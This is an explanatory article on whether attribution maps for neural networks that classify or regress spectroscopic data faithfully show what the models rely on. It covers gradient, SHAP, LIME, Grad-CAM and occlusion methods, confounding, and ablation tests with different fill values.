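# Testing whether attribution maps for spectral neural networks show what the model uses

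## Spectra, the networks that read them, and how attribution maps are made

A spectrum records how strongly a sample absorbs, emits or scatters radiation at each of many wavelengths or energies. Chemists use spectra to find out which substances a sample contains and in what amounts, and astronomers use them to estimate the temperature and composition of stars. A computer stores a spectrum as a list of numbers, one for each measured point, such as a wavelength. These points are called channels. *The SHAP Explainer Model for Binary Classifiers Detecting Functional Groups in Molecules*, a study of networks that detect chemical groups, uses infrared spectra with 3,106 channels each.

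Neural networks are now a common way to turn such a list into an answer, like the name of a drug or the sugar content of a fruit. Their weights often number in the millions and mean little to a chemist, so researchers often publish an attribution map alongside the predictions. The map gives each channel or region of the spectrum a score meant to show how much it mattered to the model's output. Making the map takes a few lines of code, but it is much harder to tell whether the network relies on the high-scoring regions, partly because of the spectra themselves.

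### A Raman spectrum and a near-infrared spectrum

In Raman spectroscopy, a laser of a single colour shines on a sample. Most of the light that the molecules scatter keeps its energy, but a small share gains or loses a little by exchanging energy with the molecules' vibrations. *SpecReX* (2025), a paper on an attribution method for Raman data, explains that each kind of vibration shifts the light's energy by a characteristic amount. A plot of the scattered light's intensity against the energy shift, measured in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹), therefore has peaks whose positions indicate particular chemical bonds.

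In *Interpretable Multiscale Convolutional Neural Network for Classification and Feature Visualization*, Chin, Chang and Chao (2025) applied part of the cholera toxin to patches of cell membrane on a metal surface that amplifies the Raman signal. As the dose rose, peaks about 20 cm⁻¹ wide grew near 975, 1061, 1132, 1360 and 1390 cm⁻¹, which they matched to amino acids. Bands near 1265, 1550 and 1650 cm⁻¹, typical of protein structure, also changed. The width of a peak depends partly on how much a bond's surroundings vary. A bond with the same surroundings in every molecule gives a narrow peak, while bonds in proteins and lipids have many slightly different surroundings, so their frequencies spread and the peak broadens.

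The peaks sit on a smooth background signal, the baseline, which in biological samples comes largely from fluorescence. Spectra also contain noise, and Sineesh and Kamsali (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Raman Spectroscopy Across Open-Source Datasets*, also list traces of cosmic rays hitting the detector. At the lowest toxin dose, none of the peaks that Chin and colleagues had picked out differed significantly between treated and untreated membrane. Their network still told the two apart with 99.2% accuracy. In such a case, a chemist cannot guess from the spectra what the network is using.

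Near-infrared spectra, by contrast, have weak, broad bands that overlap, because light between roughly 750 and 2500 nanometres excites overtones and combinations of the basic vibrations. Passos (2026), in *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics*, uses the sugar in fresh fruit as the running example. Fruit is often 85–90% water, and water produces a band centred near 970 nm that is 50 to 100 nm wide at half its height. Sugar has bands near 910–930 nm and weaker ones around 850–870 nm, but they are typically orders of magnitude fainter than the water signal and are almost hidden in its shoulder. A model may therefore predict sugar accurately without detecting a sugar peak. Passos argues that it often responds to a slight change in the shape of the water band, which dissolved sugar shifts or broadens and which temperature also alters.

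### Why channels move together

The main statistical difficulty with spectral data is collinearity, or strong correlation between inputs. In the fruit example, a change in the water band extends over 80 nm. With a measurement every 2 nm, the change covers 40 channels, which all change together, so one channel can substitute for another. Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model eXplainer*, therefore treat spectral zones as single units. A zone is a contiguous run of channels, usually a peak or a band.

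Distance along the spectrum does not remove the problem. To a first approximation the spectrum of a mixture is a sum of the spectra of its components:

$$x_i = \sum_m c_m\, s_{m,i} + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal in channel $i$, $c_m$ the amount of compound $m$, $s_{m,i}$ the signal that one unit of the pure compound gives in that channel, $b_i$ the baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. Doubling $c_m$ doubles every peak of that compound, wherever it stands. If the amounts vary independently, the baseline stays fixed and the noise is independent from channel to channel, the covariance of two channels is

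$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \sum_m \mathrm{Var}(c_m)\, s_{m,i}\, s_{m,j} \qquad (i \neq j),$$

which is large whenever the same varying compound has a strong peak in both. A baseline that rises and falls from sample to sample ties still more channels together.

Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*, used this additive principle to build artificial Raman spectra from a library of pure biochemicals. In one experiment the two classes differed only in the presence of DNA. DNA adds several peaks at once, and any one of them might be enough to tell the classes apart. The experimenters therefore knew what separated the classes but could not control which peaks their network would learn.

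### Preprocessing

Most laboratories adjust their spectra before a model receives them. A common step is standard normal variate scaling, which centres and rescales each spectrum separately:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all channels of that one spectrum. It removes differences in overall level and brightness, which in near-infrared work often reflect particle size and scattering more than chemistry.

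Derivatives are the other standard tool. The first derivative replaces each value with the local slope, which removes a constant offset. The second derivative gives the local curvature, which also removes a linear trend. Plain differences between neighbouring channels amplify noise, so chemists usually apply a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a low-order polynomial to a sliding window of channels and takes the derivative of the fitted curve.

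Scaling and differentiation both affect how to read a map, because the scores usually refer to the spectrum that the network received. After scaling, every value depends slightly on the whole spectrum. The first derivative is zero at the top of a peak and most extreme on its flanks, so a map that highlights the flanks may still refer to the peak.

### A small convolutional network

The network in Fukuhara, Fujiwara and colleagues (2020), in *Feature visualization of Raman spectrum analysis with deep convolutional neural network*, is small enough to follow from end to end. Its task was to tell nine medicines apart from Raman spectra of 1,451 channels, covering 350 to 1,800 cm⁻¹. The basic operation is a one-dimensional convolution, in which a short row of $k$ weights, the filter, slides along the spectrum and produces a weighted sum at each position:

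$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_j\, x_{i+j}$$

Training sets a filter's weights. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, for example, computes a local slope. Passos cites several studies in which filters trained on raw spectra came to resemble derivatives or smoothing, which chemists also apply by hand.

Fukuhara and colleagues used 64 filters, each eight channels wide. They first tried widths from 8 to 128 on synthetic peaks four channels wide, and the narrowest filters gave the maps that followed the peaks most closely. Each filter produces an activation map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. An activation function then leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, and a pooling step halves the length by keeping only the largest value in each short stretch. A second round of convolution and pooling leaves 363 positions, each of which draws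 on roughly 25 neighbouring channels of the original spectrum.

Up to this point the network treats a peak the same way wherever it occurs. The next layer takes location into account. It is a dense layer of 128 units with a separate weight for every position in every activation map, about three million weights in all. A last layer turns the 128 values into nine scores, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to one. With four training spectra per medicine, the network classified all the test spectra correctly.

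Others build much larger models. Sineesh and Kamsali's benchmark includes one of the first convolutional networks for Raman data, which has close to 16 million parameters and three convolutional layers with filters 21, 11 and 5 channels wide. It also includes a transformer, an architecture that relates distant parts of the input directly, with 85 million parameters.

### Eight ways to score a channel

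Write $f(x)$ for the output under study, usually the score of one class or a predicted concentration. The plain gradient scores each channel by the rate at which the output changes when that channel alone changes slightly:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

A single backward pass through the network, which is also used in training, computes the values for all channels. Many authors then take the absolute values. The term "saliency map" refers to these gradient-based maps.

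Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the signal present in the channel:

$$a_i = x_i\, g_i(x)$$

For a purely linear model with no constant term these scores add up exactly to the output.

Integrated gradients extends the idea to curved functions. It needs a reference spectrum $x'$, for instance all zeros or the average of the dataset, and accumulates the gradient along the straight path from there to the real spectrum:

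$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the map divides up the difference between the two outputs. In practice, an average over a few dozen or more steps approximates the integral.

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over $N$ copies of the spectrum, each with fresh random noise $\eta_n$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_i(x + \eta_n)$$

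The user chooses the strength of the noise.

Grad-CAM works inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. If $A^k_j$ is the value of activation map $k$ at position $j$, and the layer has $J$ positions, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_j}, \qquad L_j = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_j\Bigr)$$

The method weights each activation map by how much the output depends on it, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative values in the sum to zero to produce the attribution map. Fukuhara and colleagues sum the gradients instead of averaging them as the usual formula does, which rescales the map without changing its shape. Because pooling has shortened the layer, software stretches the map back to the length of the spectrum.

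Occlusion needs no view of the inside. It overwrites a zone $Z$ with a fill value $r$, such as zero, the mean, or a line joining the two edges of the gap, and records how far the output falls:

$$a_Z = f(x) - f(x_{Z \leftarrow r})$$

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, overwrites many random combinations of zones and fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \pi(z_n)\Bigl(f(x_{z_n}) - \beta_0 - \sum_m \beta_m z_{n,m}\Bigr)^2$$

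The entry $z_{n,m}$ is 1 if altered copy $n$ keeps zone $m$ and 0 if a fill value replaces it, and $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficient $\beta_m$ is the score of zone $m$. *Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data* (Contreras and Bocklitz, 2024) describes this method applied to a network that estimates the conductivity of a solution from the light of a plasma. The zones were six segments of the spectrum, one for each emission line.

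SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. For a set $M$ of $n$ channels or zones, the score of member $m$ is

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\Bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the members of $S$ keep their real values. The rest take reference values, for example the average of each channel, as Arrighi, Zullich and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models*, explain. The score is thus an average over all possible subsets, and Contreras and Bocklitz warn readers not to take it for the change that would follow from deleting one feature.

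The number of subsets doubles with every added channel, so nobody computes the sum exactly for a spectrum of 3,106 channels. KernelSHAP estimates it from a sample of subsets. Gradient SHAP averages integrated gradients over a range of reference spectra. Blake and colleagues chose it because it is common in Raman work, and they tried three kinds of reference: the spectrum's own mean, the mean of the dataset, and a random spectrum from another class.

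| Method | Access to gradients | Comparison values | Convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | yes | none | no |
| Gradient times input | yes | none | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | reference spectrum | no |
| SmoothGrad | yes | none, but a noise level | no |
| Grad-CAM | yes | none | yes |
| Occlusion | no | fill value | no |
| LIME | no | fill value | no |
| SHAP | only for gradient SHAP | one or more reference spectra | no |

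These requirements limit which attribution methods a laboratory can use. Much spectral analysis still uses partial least squares (PLS), a linear method that compresses many correlated channels into a few components. PLS has no convolutional layer, so Blake and colleagues had to drop Grad-CAM from the comparison when they turned to a PLS classifier for infrared spectra of mouth tissue.

### How the methods reached spectroscopy

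Long before they had these tools, spectroscopists ranked channels using the coefficients of linear models or variable importance in projection (VIP) scores, which rate each channel's contribution to a PLS model. Gradient maps of neural networks had appeared by 2017, when Fabbro, Venn and colleagues differentiated a network's estimates of temperature, surface gravity and metal content with respect to every channel of a star's spectrum in *An Application of Deep Learning in the Analysis of Stellar Spectra*.

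The systematic review by Contreras and Bocklitz gives the best count of later work, covering journal articles up to June 2023. They kept 21 studies from 259 search results, the earliest from 2020. Nine studies used SHAP, four used Grad-CAM or its predecessor CAM, four used other gradient methods, and three used LIME or similar masking; some used more than one method. The search terms included "explainable" or "explainability", so the review undercounts older work that used other terms, such as the stellar maps. In 2026, Ribeiro and colleagues still cite its finding that SHAP was the most common method.

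The use of attribution maps for spectra varies between fields. Arrighi and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred papers on food quality and found that most of the food-safety studies used images, typically with Grad-CAM or a related method. Only one food-safety study explained a model of spectra, also with Grad-CAM. For blood-plasma diagnostics with metal-enhanced Raman spectra, *Gold- or Silver-Nanoparticle SERS Platforms for Plasma-Based Diagnostics and AI-Driven Analysis* describes CAM, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients as routine. Some users want maps to guide design as well as to provide reassurance. In agriculture, according to *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopic agricultural quality assessment* (2025), knowing which wavelengths matter would help engineers make portable, cheaper instruments.

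Every method in the 21 studies came from image analysis or general multivariate statistics, as did the habit of judging the result by eye. Passos reports that most published studies of near-infrared networks produce a map and then check whether the highlighted wavelengths overlap with known absorption bands. Many Raman studies of cancer had no map to check. The 2022 review *Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopy Data for Classifying Cancers* found that most attempts to link a classifier to biochemistry compared the average spectra of the classes and explained the visible differences, which yields only a "post hoc narrative" that may not match what the model used.

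Checking a map by eye tests its plausibility, meaning whether it agrees with what a spectroscopist expects, but not its faithfulness, meaning whether it shows what the model uses. In Fukuhara and colleagues' study of nine medicines, the maps from a small network highlighted the peaks a chemist would pick, such as those near 1,600 cm⁻¹ for one painkiller and 360 cm⁻¹ for a rhinitis remedy. They called the result "chemically guaranteed" discrimination. A deeper version of the network was just as accurate, but for some medicines its map highlighted only background. They supposed that this network had learned to use the absence of strong peaks. That may be right, but an unfaithful map of a network that used the ordinary peaks could look the same.

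## What it means for a map to be faithful

The deeper network in the study of nine medicines may have relied on the absence of peaks, or its map may have been wrong. Telling these apart requires a standard for maps that does not depend on what a chemist expects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied one for language models. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Blake and colleagues use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness.

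For a network that reads spectra, a map is faithful to the degree that the model's output depends on the zones with high scores and hardly depends on the zones with low scores. Measuring this dependence means changing a zone and seeing what happens to the output, so the definition is incomplete until someone specifies the change. The definition also applies to one trained model at a time, and usually to one spectrum and one output.

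Researchers test a map's faithfulness indirectly because nobody can directly compare it with the millions of multiplications in a network, even though anyone with the weights can trace every one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Blake and colleagues accordingly call their maps faithful only "under the specified perturbation scheme".

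Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A map is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that every method will be wrong for some inputs. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of similar inputs.

### Plausibility, accuracy and truth about the sample

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should rely on human judgement. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that helping users does not make an explanation faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better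 decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured faithfulness and plausibility separately on eight sets of X-ray fluorescence and gamma-ray spectra. To measure faithfulness, they set zones of each spectrum to zero in order of rank and recorded how much the model's output changed. To measure plausibility, which they call domain alignment, they counted how many top-ranked zones appeared on an expert list of meaningful signals. On multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of dense layers, SHAP was more faithful than their own method, SMX (p = 0.009), but its top-ranked zones matched the expert list less well (p = 0.016). They acknowledge that SMX has some advantage in domain alignment because it works within zones that experts drew in advance.

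Accuracy compares the model's predictions with the right answers, whereas faithfulness compares the map with the model. A faithful map of a wrong prediction shows what caused the error, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg also object to scoring explanations against human annotations of what the model should have used.

A map can also be faithful without showing what distinguishes the samples. Blake and colleagues contrast such a map with a difference spectrum, which is the average spectrum of one class minus that of the other. The difference spectrum shows where the classes differ, while a faithful map shows which of those differences the model uses. In their DNA mixtures, the network seems to have used only some of the DNA peaks. Neither shows that a highlighted band causes a disease.

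### From a highlighted band to learned chemistry

Published studies often run these properties together in a single short argument, which has five steps when written out:

1. The map gives a high score to a certain zone.
2. So the model relies on that zone.
3. The zone contains a known band of the substance of interest.
4. So the model relies on the signal of that substance.
5. So the model has learned the chemistry, and its predictions will hold for new samples.

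Anyone can check the scores and the position of the band, but the other three steps are inferences. Going from a high score to reliance on the zone assumes that the map is faithful. Going from the zone to the substance assumes that nothing else useful to the model affects the same channels. The final step also assumes that whatever the model uses will behave the same way in other samples and on other instruments.

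Sun, Chiappini and Nepal (2026) make a similar argument in *TwinSpecNet* about a network that estimates the composition of stars from noisy near-infrared spectra. They computed plain gradients of the predicted iron, silicon and aluminium contents for two giant stars and compared them with a list of known absorption lines. The gradients were largest at lines of the element being predicted. They say this confirms that the network's predictions come from physically motivated features "rather than from spurious correlations or continuum features".

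The match is some evidence that the network uses the aluminium lines, since a network that ignored them would have no gradient there. But gradients do not show how much of the estimate comes from those lines and how much from many weak sensitivities elsewhere. Sun and colleagues do not expect the network to recover stars with abnormal aluminium, which are rare in its training data. Such a failure would be natural if the network relied partly on whatever usually accompanies aluminium, although noise in the spectra would also pull its estimates towards typical values.

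### Water in fruit and magnesium in stars

The argument can fail even when the map is perfectly faithful. Passos considers a map that highlights the 970 nm water band in a network that predicts the sugar in fruit. The map is consistent with a real mechanism, since sugar changes the band's shape, but the network could also be responding to temperature or to scattering, which varies with the fruit's texture and the probe's contact with it. If either of these varied with sugar in the training data, the network could have learned to use it instead.

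A small calculation shows why no map can settle the matter. Let $d$ be the distortion of the water band, $s$ the sugar content and $T$ the temperature, both measured from their averages, and suppose that

$$d = \alpha s + \beta T$$

Suppose also that the sweeter fruit in the training set happened to be warmer, so that $T = \gamma s$. A network can then predict sugar from the band alone:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{d}{\alpha + \beta\gamma}$$

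If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the distortion comes from sugar. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta\gamma = 1$, it comes entirely from temperature, and the network is measuring temperature. In both cases $\hat{s} = d$, so the network computes the same function of the spectrum, and any attribution method that uses only the network and the spectrum will produce the same map. Telling the two cases apart requires fruit whose temperature varies independently of its sugar. The second case is a realistic worry because recent work, cited by Passos, predicts temperature from this type of spectrum.

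Stars with little iron are a case where the correlated signal comes from another element. In *Generalization from Low- to Moderate-Resolution Spectra with Neural Networks*, Zhao, Ting and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate iron from LAMOST survey spectra, then applied them to spectra from another survey, DESI. For stars with less than a tenth of the Sun's iron, they plotted the absolute gradient of the iron estimate at each wavelength. The gradient was largest at a hydrogen line, then at a group of magnesium lines, and only then at the iron lines.

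Zhao and colleagues suggest that the networks use hydrogen to estimate a star's temperature and surface gravity, infer its overall metal content from magnesium, and then refine that estimate with the weak iron lines, much as a human expert would. This is a reasonable guess, but gradients alone cannot establish it. The size of a gradient measures how steeply the output responds to a change at a line, not how much the line contributes or at what stage, and Zhao and colleagues did not test their explanation by removing lines.

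If they are right, the iron estimate is partly a measurement of magnesium. This works for stars in which the two elements rise and fall together, but their ratio varies. The same study uses a second network to estimate the ratio of magnesium and similar elements to iron, because that ratio separates two populations in the disk of the Milky Way. A star with an unusual ratio could get the wrong iron value even if the network's map highlights only real absorption lines. Zhao and colleagues propose training on temperature, gravity and the magnesium ratio together with iron, so that the maps would highlight mainly iron lines.

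The case also shows that a map can easily look plausible. The ranking with hydrogen and magnesium at the top seemed physically sensible, but so would one with iron at the top.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

A model can rely on a zone in at least two ways. The zone is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction. It is sufficient if removing everything else leaves the prediction unchanged.

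Suppose a model outputs 1 if peak A or peak B is present and 0 otherwise. If a spectrum contains both peaks, removing just one leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Each peak is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary, so a test that removes one peak at a time would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither.

Different attribution methods give different scores here without any of them making a mistake. Occlusion gives peak A a score of 0. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the peaks could be added. Peak A raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its score is ½. Blake and colleagues use a responsibility score of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is, roughly, the number of other zones that the peak needs in order to produce the prediction. Since A needs no help, its score is 1. The results change if the model requires both peaks:

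| Score of peak A | Either peak is enough | Both peaks are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ |
| Responsibility | 1 | ½ |

SHAP gives the same score in both columns, so a reader of the map could not tell whether the model needs both peaks or can work with either one alone.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give stricter definitions from logic. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of inputs whose values fix the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason and necessary if it belongs to all of them. For the spectrum with two peaks, A and B are each a sufficient reason, so both are relevant and neither is necessary. In a spectrum that contains only A, A is necessary. If a spectrum contains neither peak, the model outputs 0 because both are missing.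 The two empty places are then necessary, so a map that highlights only background can be correct.

A network on real spectra has no clean switch for "absent", so the result depends on the fill value. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, who work on time series and not on spectra, draw random fill values from the range that is normal at each moment. They then combine the two relations in one probability:

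$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(\text{keeping only the region preserves the prediction, and replacing it changes the prediction})$$

If the fill contains no peaks, this is 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for the pair.

Ma and colleagues' motivating example is a hypothetical model that detects heart attacks in electrocardiograms. One segment of the trace rises in some leads while a matching segment falls in the opposite leads. They suppose that either segment alone preserves the diagnosis, but that only masking the rise reverses it. This is impossible under the definitions of Capdevielle and Cifuentes, because if the fall fixes the diagnosis whatever else changes, masking the rise cannot reverse it. The example works only under the weaker test, where a region is sufficient if it preserves the diagnosis when the rest of the trace is replaced with one particular fill. The real values in the rest of the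 trace may still count against the diagnosis. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a region is sufficient even if they agree about the model.

The problem is common in spectra because compounds such as DNA have several peaks. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests which erase parts of the input assume the parts contribute independently. The either-peak model breaks that assumption.

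### When a faithful map looks wrong

Passos warns that networks can exploit the baseline of a particular instrument, the scattering pattern of a batch or the packaging around a sample. These shortcuts work as long as the measuring conditions stay the same. A faithful map of a network that uses one would highlight regions that make no chemical sense, and a researcher who chooses methods by plausibility would reject it for a map that highlights the expected peaks. Blake and colleagues argue that explanations of such models may be valuable because they expose weaknesses that accuracy figures don't show.

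An odd map may still be the fault of either the model or the attribution method, and comparing two models does not easily show which. Blake and colleagues trained two networks to detect abnormal tissue in the oesophagus, with accuracies of 89.7% and 81.5%, and found that their maps highlighted different regions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so different maps would count against the method. The assumption does not strictly apply to these two networks, because some of their predictions differed. It is also a poor assumption for spectra. If peaks A and B always occur together in real samples, a model that uses only A and a model that uses only B will agree on every sample, but their faithful maps will have nothing in common.

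Some models have learned too little to be worth interpreting. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, two of the multilayer perceptrons did no better on test spectra than always guessing the more common class. One classified soil fertility from gamma-ray spectra with 44% accuracy, although 70% of the samples belonged to one class. The other classified sediments with 50% accuracy on two equally common classes. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explanations of such models tended to mix noisy background with genuine element signals, whichever method produced them. They propose a "performance gate", in which researchers confirm that a model predicts well before they interpret its maps.

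The rule is sensible, but it guards against wrong chemical conclusions more than against unfaithful maps. The gamma-ray network had classified all its training spectra correctly, so it had probably memorised accidental details, and a map that highlighted background may have accurately shown what it used. Overall accuracy is also too weak a criterion. A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, scored 72% on the same soil task while recognising only 12% of the samples in one class. Both failed networks were among the eight used to compare SHAP and SMX, so the result for domain alignment rests partly on models that had learned little chemistry.

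### Interpretation as attempted falsification

Passos concludes that researchers should use maps to try to refute a claim about a model, and not to illustrate a story they already believe. A claim such as "this network predicts sugar from the water band" has consequences that could turn out to be false. Ideally researchers write them down before training, including which region they will disturb and how large a drop in performance would support the claim. For the water band, Passos suggests a prediction about its shoulders. At a minimum, he asks for four checks:

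- Faithfulness: remove, shuffle, cover or reinsert the highlighted regions, and measure how much the prediction or the accuracy changes.
- Stability: repeat the attribution with different training seeds, resampled data and other reasonable preprocessing.
- Sanity checks: make maps for networks with random weights or random labels, to see whether the method produces convincing patterns anyway.
- Method agreement: compare methods that work on different principles, and look for regions that all of them highlight.

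Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove that methods are unfaithful, since every method will fail somewhere. This objection largely does not apply to Passos's proposal, because it tests a specific claim about a specific network. In the agreement check, however, disagreement does not by itself refute a map. In the either-peak model, for example, occlusion and the responsibility score disagree completely although both are correct.

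A sugar model that reads temperature could pass all four checks. Removing the water band would ruin its predictions, its maps could be stable, and different methods could agree on them. Passos's wider recommendations do more about this problem. His reporting protocol asks authors to publish six things:

1. the full architecture and training settings;
2. how they divided the data, and why;
3. the complete preprocessing;
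4. the data and code, or a full description if they cannot share them;
5. the uncertainty of every reported result;
6. tests of faithfulness and stability, and sanity checks, wherever they make claims about mechanism.

How the data are split matters most when a model may be using temperature to predict sugar. A random split puts fruit from the same warm afternoon into both the training and the test set, so sugar and temperature stay linked in both. Passos recommends holding out whole batches, seasons, instruments or temperature ranges instead. If sugar and temperature are no longer linked in the held-out fruit, a model that relies on temperature will lose accuracy there, even if its attribution map looks convincing.

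## Ablation: removing a spectral region and measuring the change

Ablation is the most direct way to check whether a model relies on the regions that a map highlights. It uses the same operation as occlusion, but to test an existing map, which can come from any method.

### The procedure, with celery as an example

*A three-dimensional convolutional neural network with joint spectral–spatial attention* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to detect cheaper plant material, such as parsley, in chopped celery. Its input is a hyperspectral image with a 224-channel spectrum, from 433 to 958 nm, for every pixel. The network sorts each dish into one of seven levels of adulteration, from 0 to 50%, and classified 95.2% of the test dishes correctly. Some of its layers learn a weight for each part of the spectrum. The three windows with the largest weights were a chlorophyll absorption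 band, the steep rise in reflectance just beyond it, and the near edge of the water band.

Large weights do not prove that the network relies on a window, so Gao and colleagues replaced the values in each window with the training-set average and ran the network again. Accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points when they replaced 668–692 nm, by 5.1 for 700–742 nm and by 3.4 for 944–958 nm. Replacing windows of similar width in the green and in the near-infrared lowered accuracy by less than 2 points each.

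The general procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the zones, from the map, from the valleys between peaks or from an expert's list.
2. Choose a fill value.
3. Overwrite the zone with it in every test spectrum.
4. Run the model as it is, with no further training.
5. Record the change in the output for each spectrum, or in accuracy for the whole test set.
6. Repeat with many randomly placed zones of the same width.

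For $N$ test spectra the average change is

$$\Delta_Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(f(x_n) - f(x_{n,\,Z \leftarrow r})\Bigr)$$

and if $B$ random zones give the changes $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_B$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \Delta_b \ge \Delta_Z\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a zone chosen blindly would do as much damage. With 99 random zones, none of them as damaging as the highlighted one, $p$ is 0.01.

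Window width affects the comparison in the celery study. The three windows are 24, 42 and 14 nm wide, and removing the water edge lowers accuracy more per nanometre than removing the wider window that ranks above it. The test set has only 84 dishes, so each dish accounts for 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Removing the water edge lowers accuracy by the equivalent of about three dishes, compared with fewer than two for the comparison windows. The evidence for the water edge is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the chlorophyll band.

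The choice of measurement can also hide a real effect. A two-class network might convert a score of 10 into a probability of 0.99995 and a score of 5 into 0.993, so removing a zone can halve the score while barely changing the probability. Averaging can also mislead. *Application of convolutional neural networks for prediction of disinfection by-products* set 20,000 random patches of fluorescence spectra to zero, one at a time, and averaged the difference between the original and new predictions over the test samples. The published formula keeps the sign of each difference, so if a patch raises the estimate for half of the samples and lowers it equally for the rest, the average is zero even though every prediction depends on the patch.

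### From "the output changed" to "the model used the zone"

The inference holds only if all of the following are true:

- The fill removes the information in the zone and adds none of its own.
- The rest of the spectrum stays the same.
- The model handles the altered spectrum as it handles ordinary ones.
- An equally large change elsewhere would have had less effect.

Inferring from an unchanged output that the model does not use the removed zone requires a further assumption, that nothing left in the spectrum can serve the same purpose. The disinfection study makes this inference when it treats a patch as unused if the predictions stay close to the original ones. The inference would fail for a model that needs either one of two peaks but not both.

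The best-known objection to ablation is that accuracy may fall because the altered spectrum is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the peak is missing. Training shapes a network's output for ordinary spectra but hardly constrains its output for a spectrum with a flat gap in the middle.

The comparison with random zones partly answers the objection. If any gap could confuse the celery network, the windows in the green should have done as much harm as the chlorophyll window, but they did less. Unlike most spectral networks, this one was also trained on spectra with gaps. Gao and colleagues randomly masked stretches covering up to 8% of the spectral range, or about 42 nm, which is the width of their widest test window.

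However, removing regions of equal width does not necessarily change the spectrum by equal amounts. Replacing a quiet stretch of background with a straight line barely changes the spectrum, while replacing a tall peak changes it drastically. A stricter control would match the size of the change as well as the width, for example by adding an artificial dip of the same depth where the map shows no attribution. Some researchers instead retrain the model on spectra with gaps, which raises other problems.

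### What to put in the gap

No fill value means "nothing here" for every kind of spectrum. Each leaves its own artefact:

| Fill value | What it leaves in the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Zero | on a raw spectrum, a cliff at each edge |
| Minimum of the spectrum | a trench wherever the background lies above its lowest point |
| Mean of the spectrum | a plateau, usually above the background and below the peaks |
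| Average spectrum of the dataset | an average peak in the usual place, with steps at the edges |
| Linear join between the edges | a smooth, noiseless stretch with a kink at each end |
| Quadratic join with noise | a natural-looking stretch that may contain a slight hump or dip |
| Spectrum from another class | real peaks of that class, with steps if the backgrounds differ |

*SpecReX* warns that setting a region of a Raman spectrum to zero makes it resemble one where the detector has saturated. The network may have learned something about such faults, or may never have been trained on one. The method therefore replaces the region with a straight line between its edges, plus a little random noise, to imitate a region with no Raman peaks. The later version by Blake and colleagues uses a quadratic curve instead.

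The choice of fill had a large effect in a test on synthetic spectra whose classes differed only in added peaks. With the same network and method, the share of the responsibility map's total score that fell on those peaks was 9% with the minimum as fill, 22% with the mean, 44% with the linear join and 56% with the quadratic join. The share for gradient SHAP was between 18% and 26% across three reference spectra, so a responsibility map with the mean as fill was no better than SHAP. Differences between attribution methods can therefore be partly due to the fill. The success of the joins also depends on the test, because narrow peaks on a smooth background are the easiest features for a curve to remove.

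A join works best if both edges of the zone reach the background. *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME* (Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues, 2024) places the edges in the valleys between peaks, which also avoids cutting a peak in half. If the dataset is varied enough, the method fills a zone with the same zone from another measured spectrum rather than with a join. Otherwise it smooths or sharpens the original. A zone from another spectrum contains realistic peaks and noise, but smoothing barely alters a broad band, so it may leave most of the information in place.

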